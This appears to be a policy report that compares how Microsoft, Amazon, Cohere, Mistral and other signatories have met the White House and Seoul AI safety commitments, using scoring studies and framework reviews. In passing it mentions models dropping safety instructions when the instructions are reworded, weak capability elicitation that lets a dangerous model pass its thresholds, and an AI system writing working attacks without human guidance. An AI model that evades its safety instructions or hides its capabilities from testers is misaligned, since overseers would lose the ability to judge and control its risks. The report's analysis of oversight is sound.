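# Safety Commitment Records of Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and the Korean, Gulf and Chinese Signatories

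## What the companies promised in Washington and Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, most leading AI developers made voluntary safety promises to governments. Starting in July 2023, 16 companies signed the White House commitments, a list of eight promises on safety, security and public trust. Another set, the Seoul commitments, dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and 20 companies have signed it. In its main commitment, each company promises to publish a document on how it handles severe risks from its most capable models.

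Researchers and journalists have mostly watched Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Eleven other signatories have received much less attention: Microsoft and Amazon; Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses; Mistral, the best-known French developer; Naver and Samsung in South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both in Abu Dhabi; and the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Whether these companies kept their word depends on exactly what they signed, and the Washington and Seoul texts are both less demanding than the headlines suggested.

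### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the signatories by round. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023. Apple was last, on 26 July 2024, the date of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*. Only Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, of the eleven less-watched companies, made these promises.

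The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, meaning that testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
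3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, for example through bug bounties.
5. Build watermarks or other markers of origin, so that people can tell when audio or images come from AI.
6. Publish a report with every significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests the company ran.
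7. Prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Much of what the companies promised is limited in scope. In July 2023, any promise that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The second-round version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company" that signs.

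Five of the eight promises (red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarks and public reports) apply only to models or systems "in scope". Under the July wording, a company could release a model on a par with GPT-4 without red-teaming it or publishing a report on it. The September wording called for both if the model beat the company's own previous best. The September document does not make clear whether the new wording also applies to the first seven signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon. Wang and colleagues describe it as a change to the scope of the commitments, without distinguishing the first seven signatories from the later ones.

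The September text is broader than the July one but looser. Companies need only consider the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification the July text lacks. They share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allow. A new opening passage adds that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in building and supplying AI.

In both versions the companies intend the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text does not name a jurisdiction, so one could argue that a state law such as California's Senate Bill 53 has already replaced some of the promises for the companies it covers. That law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. No federal law has replaced any of the promises.

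### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the second set of commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added more names to the official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

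The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris in February 2025. The first 16 companies had almost nine months to do so. If the same deadline applied to the four that signed later, they had a few days.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies must do. Before releasing a model, and where appropriate before and during training, a company must assess what harm the model could do. It then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples. It must also describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the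 companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, before the summit. OpenAI's framework shows how they work. One of its thresholds, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework rules out deploying such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI itself sets the threshold, tests its models and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Seoul text encourages input from governments and outside evaluators, mostly "as appropriate".

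The remaining paragraphs require companies to assign staff and resources to the work, keep their commitments and report publicly on how they do so. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

A definition at the end of the text limits the commitments to frontier AI, meaning "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This threshold is slightly lower than the one set in Washington in July 2023, because a model only has to match the most advanced ones. It also rises whenever those models improve.

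The Seoul signatories also affirmed that they would implement current best practices, listing a condensed version of the eight White House promises. Mistral, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies never signed in Washington, but in Seoul they agreed to red-team their frontier models, protect their weights and report publicly on capabilities and limits.

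The other passage lets the companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this lets them change the promise to halt. That has some practical importance because the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

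From the first day, executives emphasized different things. In the UK government's announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns and wanted effort to go first to the risks "most likely to create problems". Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute repeated that the institute releases its language models as open source. Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke of risks that may emerge at the frontier as capabilities advance, which is closer to the subject of the commitments.

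### Who has published a framework

Three kinds of document recur in the companies' records. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A model card, which some companies call a system card, describes one model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The third is a company's answers to a voluntary questionnaire on seven areas of AI safety and governance, part of the G7 Hiroshima reporting framework launched in February 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full.

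Only a safety framework fulfils the central promise made in Seoul. A model card is the closest match to the report called for in the sixth White House promise. Hiroshima reporting is separate, and neither set of commitments requires it. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute compares, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers to the Hiroshima process by June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, which is not based in a G7 country, had not.

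METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks the frameworks. In December 2025 it listed 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories as having published one, two as having published something else, and six as having published nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades 12 frameworks. The table gives each title as of December 2025.

| Seoul signatory | Signed in Seoul round of | Signed White House commitments | Safety framework |
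| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | May 2024 | July 2023 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | July 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Cohere | May 2024 | September 2023 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| G42 | May 2024 | No | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Google | May 2024 | July 2023 | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Magic | February 2025 | No | AGI Readiness Policy |
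| Meta | May 2024 | July 2023 | Frontier AI Framework |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | July 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Naver | May 2024 | No | AI Safety Framework |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | September 2023 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | July 2023 | Preparedness Framework |
| xAI | May 2024 | No | Risk Management Framework |
| IBM | May 2024 | September 2023 | Something else: a summary of its existing AI governance |
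| Samsung | May 2024 | No | Something else: a framework for on-device AI |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | No | None as of December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | July 2023 | None as of December 2025 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | No | None as of December 2025 |
| Mistral | May 2024 | No | None as of June 2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | No | None as of December 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | May 2024 | No | None as of June 2026 |

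The later date for Mistral and Zhipu comes from the Future of Life Institute, which recorded both as signatories without a published framework. When Mistral previewed its Large 4 model in October 2026, it announced red-teaming with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities before releasing the weights. Safety testing of one model does not fulfill Mistral's promise of a framework.

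IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. In the March edition of its *Common Elements* report, METR (2025) mentioned their publications as "similar documents" to the frameworks. In a later, stricter list, METR wrote that IBM had described its governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's document was about AI on devices.

The twelve frameworks also differ in content. METR checked each for common elements, three of which correspond to the core of the Seoul text: capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards or a halt), conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Among the frameworks of the five less-watched companies that have one, Microsoft's and G42's have all three. Amazon's has no conditions for halting development. Naver's has only conditions for halting deployment, and Cohere's has none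 of the three.

A company without a capability threshold can still comply with the Seoul text, which also accepts thresholds based on safeguards, deployment setting or estimated risk. A policy that doesn't provide for halting development is harder to reconcile with a promise "not to develop or deploy".

### No monitoring and no penalties

Neither set of commitments created a body to check on the signatories or a penalty for falling short. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's briefing, noted that the White House announcement included no enforcement or compliance mechanism. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, pointed out that some of the promises call for outside oversight without specifying who would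 do the audits.

Wang and colleagues add that only the sixth promise, on public reports, commits companies to make information public. A company could keep the other seven without any public evidence that it had. In Seoul the signatories did promise public transparency, but in the last paragraph of the commitments they agreed only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's announcement and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

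The White House commitments lost their sponsor, the Biden administration, when Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied in general terms. Amazon mentioned continued collaboration with policymakers and "necessary safeguards" but not the commitments, and IBM argued against mandatory third-party audits. Microsoft and Anthropic declined to comment. The article has no reply from the other seven, including Cohere.

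None of the quoted companies said it was withdrawing. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

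## How the companies score on their promises and their frameworks

With no official monitor, outside researchers have done most of the checking, and two of their studies scored the companies. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded the twelve published safety frameworks. Microsoft got 73% in the first study and 18% in the second. These results are compatible because Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that a company had kept its White House commitments, while SaferAI judged the quality of the plan the company had written after the Seoul summit.

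### Thirty yes-or-no indicators

The White House text doesn't define what counts as keeping a promise. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight promises into 30 indicators, tied each one to an excerpt from the text, and wrote a test for it. The promise on bounties became two indicators and the one on public reports became seven. Each of the 16 companies gets one point or none on each indicator, for a total of 480 judgements.

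Two of the researchers scored all 480 independently, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Against that baseline, 75.6% is decent but not high. The team blamed many of the disagreements on the promises' vague wording and the companies' uneven documentation of their work.

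The rules on evidence matter most for interpreting the results. The team accepted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, so press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. The researchers collected the main documents by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more evidence on each indicator for each company. If they found no acceptable evidence, the company got zero on that indicator.

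A zero can therefore mean several things, as Cohere's three zeros show. The team found no evidence of internal red-teaming at Cohere. It found an invitation-only bug bounty, but Cohere had disclosed too little about it to earn the point. Cohere had also published tests of its model for toxicity and bias, but the indicator on safety evaluations requires tests for severe dangers such as biological weapons.

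When an indicator concerned a particular model, the team scored the one it judged to be the company's flagship at the end of 2024. These were Phi-4 for Microsoft, the Nova family for Amazon, Command R+ for Cohere and the 3.0 model for Inflection. The table shows how many points four of the companies earned on each promise.

| White House promise | Points available | Microsoft | Amazon | Cohere | Inflection | Average share, all 16 |
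| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| Bounties for outside reports | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 34% |
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 55% |
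| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 22 (73.3%) | 20 (66.7%) | 13 (43.3%) | 11 (36.7%) | 53.3% |

OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Microsoft was fourth, behind Anthropic and Google, and Amazon tied with Meta for fifth. (In the abstract on the conference proceedings page, Wang and colleagues put the overall average at 52% instead of 53%.)

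None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming across every danger on the White House list. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they got because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Microsoft missed eight points, including these three. All 16 companies earned a point for describing what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

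### Members of the Frontier Model Forum

The clearest pattern in the results is that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, scored higher than the other companies. The forum's six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places and averaged 74.4%. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues accepted Forum membership as evidence for two indicators, sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that shares information about risks. These two points out of 30 are worth almost 7 percentage points, or about a fifth of the gap. A few non-members earned one of the two points in other ways.

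It's also hard to separate Forum membership from early signing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, but the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection, which never joined the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Membership, or something that goes with it such as size, may therefore matter more than the date, though the evidence for this is only one company.

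### Full marks for making no images

Companies scored best on watermarking, with an average of 92% and full marks for 14 of the 16, but the researchers awarded some of these points by default. Cohere and Inflection got all four points without having done any watermarking, because their flagship models produce neither images nor audio. Amazon got one of its four points by default because Nova did not produce audio at the time. It earned the other three with an invisible watermark on Nova's images and videos, a tool for detecting it, and a seat on the steering committee of an industry standard for labelling content.

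The default inflates the totals of text-only developers, though it is defensible because a company can't break a promise to mark images it doesn't make. Without the four watermarking indicators, Cohere would score 9 out of 26 (35%) and Inflection 7 out of 26 (27%). Companies that make images or audio averaged about 84% on this promise, so the default doesn't fully explain the high marks.

A similar default explains a discrepancy in the results on model weights. The current version of Wang and colleagues' paper still gives the average for this promise as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. In the detailed scores, the team treats Palantir as a company that does not develop frontier models and gives it all three points by default, which produces the 22.9% average. The introduction lists Palantir with a score of zero, which brings the average down to 16.7%. The lower figure is the better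 guide to what companies disclose about protecting their weights, because Palantir's points don't reflect any security measures.

The scoring can also be generous because the team gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

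### Twelve frameworks against the standards of older industries

SaferAI had already released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. The full paper followed in December 2025, and its newest version dates from March 2026. The study takes its criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, adapted to AI, and groups them into four equally weighted dimensions:

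- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for, and how it would notice new ones.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company accepts and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment includes security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring to see whether they keep working.
- Risk governance concerns who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the process.

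For each criterion, a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly be better. A phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher drafted the scores for the first three dimensions and another drafted those for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

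| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
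| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark and says that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so these percentages aren't comparable to exam marks. It is fairer to compare them with SaferAI's "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that copies the best existing practice on every criterion. The newest version of the paper gives two values for this ceiling, 54% in the abstract and 51% in the results.

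Both values are averages of the four dimensions, and both use 47% for risk identification, 54% for risk treatment and 75% for governance. They differ only on risk analysis, where the overall figure of 54% uses 39% and the other uses 28%. But 28% is OpenAI's own score on that dimension, and OpenAI does not have the best practice on every criterion within it. On the criterion for describing how secure a model must be, OpenAI gets 10% and G42 gets 90%. The true ceiling for risk analysis must therefore be higher than 28%, which makes 54% the more plausible overall figure. On either value, a company could reach nearly three times the median using only existing practices.

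Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got the top mark on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42 scored highest for having a management committee for AI risk and for annual external audits, and Amazon for the detail of its security measures. SaferAI suggests that frontier developers might have something to learn from these companies, or that companies further from the frontier might find it easier to publish ambitious plans because they face less pressure to carry them out.

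SaferAI discloses in a footnote that it helped write the framework of G42, which placed third. A framework written with SaferAI's help will naturally contain more of what SaferAI looks for. That doesn't make the grade wrong, and SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers can check. But comparing G42's score with that of a company such as Microsoft is less independent than the other comparisons in the table.

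Small differences in score mean little. The study's discussion section gives governance scores of 42% for G42 and 27% for Microsoft, but its score table gives 38% and 24%. The researchers also acknowledge that whether a criterion is "partially" or "moderately" addressed, a difference of 25 points, is a matter of judgement.

SaferAI graded only the text of the frameworks, not model cards, research papers or conduct. This choice affects the ranking. SaferAI places Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on a wider range of safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also did not assess whether a described process would work. A company could score well for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to identify a dangerous model in time.

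The scores do reflect changes in wording. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced many instances of "would" with "may", and its scores on the affected criteria fell.

### Which frameworks provide for a halt

METR's checklist records only whether a framework contains a given element. In December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had them for halting development. Seven included a commitment to capability elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability during testing. Microsoft's, G42's and Amazon's frameworks were among the seven, while Naver's and Cohere's were not.

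Whether testers find that a model has crossed a framework's threshold depends on elicitation, meaning how thoroughly they draw out what the model can do. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If testers ask only a few plain questions, the model might seem to fall short of that threshold even though it would cross it with extra training or better tools. The company could then release the model without the extra safeguards and still comply with the wording of its framework.

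SaferAI's grades give some idea of how firm the provisions for halting development are. Microsoft and G42 both have such provisions but score 25% or less for them. The highest score is 50%, which went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. METR reads xAI's document differently from SaferAI and does not list the company among those with conditions for a halt, while SaferAI bases its 50% on a statement that xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The two agree more closely on elicitation, at least about Microsoft, which SaferAI gives 75% for matching its tests to what realistic attackers could do.

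SaferAI's top score of 34% and METR's count of eight both cover an Anthropic policy that is no longer in force. That policy still had the unilateral commitment to pause. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026, arguing mainly that the risk depends on what all developers do and that the company would fall behind if it slowed down.

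### Microsoft's 73% and 18%

Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 73.3%, or 22 points out of 30, for work from quite different parts of the company. Five points reflect documents about Phi-4, which describe its abilities, limits, proper and improper uses, and red-teaming results. Many others reflect company-wide programs, such as bug bounties, AI courses and a health research initiative. One comes from a tool that checks the origin of pictures made with DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft's customers could use through its cloud service.

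The eight missing points are just as mixed. Microsoft reported building up capacity for external red-teaming but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models. It did not describe any program for detecting insider threats to Phi or its AI services, though it may have had one. Its technical report on Phi-4 included safety results but nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

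That last zero may not reflect a broken promise, though it looks the most like one. Phi-4 is a small language model, far below the industry frontier at which the July 2023 promises began to apply. Only the September wording, based on each company's own previous best, could have covered it. Wang and colleagues scored the flagship model in either case, so Microsoft could score zero for omitting something it had never promised for that model.

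The 18% is the average of Microsoft's four marks from SaferAI, which range from 7% for risk identification to 28% for risk treatment. Like almost every other framework, Microsoft's has no real process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. It does better on some governance questions, where SaferAI gives it 90% for explaining how the framework fits into the company's wider governance and 50% for internal audit, each the highest mark of the twelve.

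Both studies cover security, though neither team inspected how any actual model was secured. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft two points out of three for protecting model weights, based on an account of its practices that Microsoft prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. SaferAI gave Microsoft 49% for the security measures in its framework, some of which apply only to high-risk models.

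Calculating a rate of adherence would require a list of every occasion on which a promise applied, such as each release of a model within scope, and a record of whether the company kept the promise. Neither study has such a list. If Microsoft published a page about an insider-threat program it had already been running for years, its score on the White House promises would rise to 76.7% with no change in its practices. If it stopped following its framework without saying so, its 18% score from SaferAI would stay the same. SaferAI reports that xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

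The eight companies that appear in both studies rank in roughly the same order. Anthropic and OpenAI lead, Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle, and Nvidia and Cohere come last. Both studies relied on what companies had published about themselves, so a company that writes more, and more precisely, will tend to do well in both. The similar rankings therefore don't confirm that the leaders behave better.

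## Cohere's narrow framework and Mistral's missing one

Cohere and Mistral both sell language models to businesses and governments, and both promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Cohere published one in February 2025 that leaves out most of the severe risks the promise was about. Mistral had published none by June 2026. The two companies doubt extreme risks for similar reasons, but Cohere published its reasons and its release procedure, so outsiders can criticize them.

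### What Cohere's framework covers

Version 1.0 of the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, by Cohere (2025), is 19 pages long. It came out on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit and about as late as the Seoul deadline allowed. In a blog post announcing it, Cohere (2025) linked the framework to the Seoul commitments and described its subject as the "real-world, practical challenges" that businesses and governments face in using AI.

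Cohere divides the risks from a model itself into malicious use, such as cybercrime, and harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as errors that disadvantage a group of people. It also considers security threats to the systems around the model, including theft of the model and tampering with its training data. The company gives four worked examples of how it weighs possible harms.

| Possible harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
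| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | A model summarizes résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | A model writes code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asks for code that could spread malware | Low | High to very high |

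These ratings are for business settings, where Cohere considers abuse material and malware unlikely because employers usually restrict what staff may do with company software. It acknowledges that the same models would carry different risks in a consumer chatbot.

The most concrete parts of the framework are about security. Before a major release, independent testers try to break into the software package that contains the model. Cohere also restricts access to unreleased model weights more tightly than access to its other systems. Wang and colleagues gave Cohere no points for protecting its weights, but their evidence cutoff was six weeks before the framework came out.

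Customers can also adjust how cautious a model is. An employer might choose a "strict" mode that blocks profanity and violence for a large workforce, while a publisher might choose a "contextual" mode that allows text about violent historical events. Where Cohere can see how people use its models, it monitors for abuse and revokes the access of abusive accounts. It can't do this when customers run a model on their own servers, so it leaves the monitoring to them.

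### The risks Cohere sets aside

Other developers' frameworks concentrate on risks that are, in Cohere's words, "described as catastrophic or severe". Cohere's examples are capabilities related to radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, and self-replication. It also mentions autonomous research and help with biological weapons. Cohere agrees that such risks are important to consider, but it doesn't center its own release decisions on them.

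Cohere's stated reason is that the evidence is weak. It says studies of whether these capabilities will arise and lead to real harm are methodologically immature, and that many lack a clear account of how the harm would occur. In biology, its main example, Cohere argues that existing research covers access to information but not the other steps an attack would require, such as obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. It adds that the research doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

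Cohere therefore deliberately limits its framework to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and openly explains why it excludes others. It also thanks researchers at two technology policy organizations, the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, for reviewing the document.

The exclusion is in tension with Cohere's earlier promise to the White House to consider several of the same dangers in its red-teaming. That promise covered only dangers relevant to a model's capabilities and use, so Cohere could argue that these weren't relevant to its business products. But someone has to check what a model can do to know that a danger is irrelevant to its capabilities.

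### How Cohere decides on a release

Cohere's chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers. The chief scientist bases this decision on a last round of performance and safety tests. Cohere's "bright line" is that a new model must show no significant regressions from versions already launched. If testers find a regression, the company investigates and fixes it before release.

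This rule can catch real problems. In one red-teaming exercise, Cohere looked for cases in which a model stopped following safety instructions when someone reworded them. It turned the results into a test and ran it on later versions to make the same weaknesses harder to reintroduce.

The rule works poorly for dangers that grow with a model's abilities. Suppose a new model could guide a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen and the previous model could not. The new model would show no regression unless Cohere tested for that ability, and a general science test might record the change as an improvement. The rule also treats the previous model as acceptable, and the framework does not define "significant", so small declines could add up over successive releases.

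The table sets the main requirements of the Seoul text beside what Cohere's framework contains.

| Seoul requirement | Cohere's framework |
| --- | --- |
| Assess a model's risks before release | Yes, mainly for harmful outputs and security weaknesses |
| Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable | No; the only general test is comparison with earlier models |
| Explain the thresholds and give specific examples | No, but Cohere explains why it focuses on other risks |
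| Describe safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds | Many safeguards, none tied to a severe-risk threshold |
| Set out a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold | Only for regressions, which Cohere fixes before release |
| Commit not to develop or deploy if safeguards are inadequate | No condition for stopping development; release waits for fixes to regressions |
| Assign responsibility | Yes, the chief scientist has the final say on release |

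Cohere published its framework on time but without the central contents. The law firm Freshfields, in its summary of the Seoul terms, reads the deadline as covering details of the thresholds as well as the framework itself. The Seoul text is about severe risks, and Cohere's "bright line" rule does not set a level of severe risk that would be too high. The rule could generously be called a threshold for withholding a model, since the Seoul text accepts several kinds of threshold, but METR did not count it as a condition for halting deployment. SaferAI gave Cohere the lowest score of the twelve frameworks.

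### Testing Cohere's argument

Cohere has a reasonable case for spending much of its effort on discrimination, insecure code and data theft. These are the harms its customers are most likely to face, and some are severe for the people affected. Its criticism of the biology research still has some merit. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model, would answer Cohere's main question most directly. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine developers it graded had run such a study on the flagship model the institute assessed.

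Other evidence has improved since Cohere wrote its framework. According to the institute's summary of company reports, Google now has experts test its models in attack scenarios and compares the results with what people can find on the web, the kind of comparison Cohere said was missing. Google also cited preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, and they found it good at pulling together published research but overconfident about whether its proposed steps would work.

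These tests have affected what companies do. Meta concluded that its Muse Spark model met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats before safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability under its own framework. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert level for such weapons. These cases show that developers can measure some of these capabilities well enough to act on the results. They don't show that Cohere's models are dangerous, since Meta, OpenAI and Google are larger developers with stronger models.

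The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger still. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Severe cyber risk is therefore now observable, as Cohere's own test requires. Cohere's framework covers malware but rates it as unlikely because of workplace controls.

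Cohere promised to update the framework as it developed new practices. METR's December 2025 list shows updates to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none to Cohere's. In May 2026 Cohere gained a high-level US government security authorization, announced by its partner Second Front (2026), which lets federal agencies use its models. The authorization fits Cohere's emphasis on security, but it covers the protection of government data and systems, not what a user could do with the model's help.

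A company can also set a threshold without believing that the danger is close. Cohere could have written that if a future model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, it would withhold the model until it had adequate safeguards. If the danger never appeared, the promise would have required little of Cohere beyond testing. When the evidence about a risk is weak, it is better to set a provisional threshold and revise it later than to have none.

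The argument about business customers is also weak because it doesn't account for openly available models. Cohere advertises Command A+ on its website as its most powerful language model yet and as "available open-source". Someone who downloads a model may not have an employer who controls how they use it, a contract with Cohere, or an account that Cohere can close. The low likelihoods for malware and abuse material depend on those controls. Cohere would need to assess separately what people could do with an openly available model outside a company.

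Cohere's framework bases the exclusion on the state of the research and describes the company's models as "cutting-edge". Cohere might have had a stronger defence if it had argued instead that its models were too far behind the frontier to pose the excluded risks.

### What Mistral promised and what it has published

In June 2026, 16 months after the Seoul deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral. Mistral had promised to publish one, so this is a clear shortfall whatever work it has done internally.

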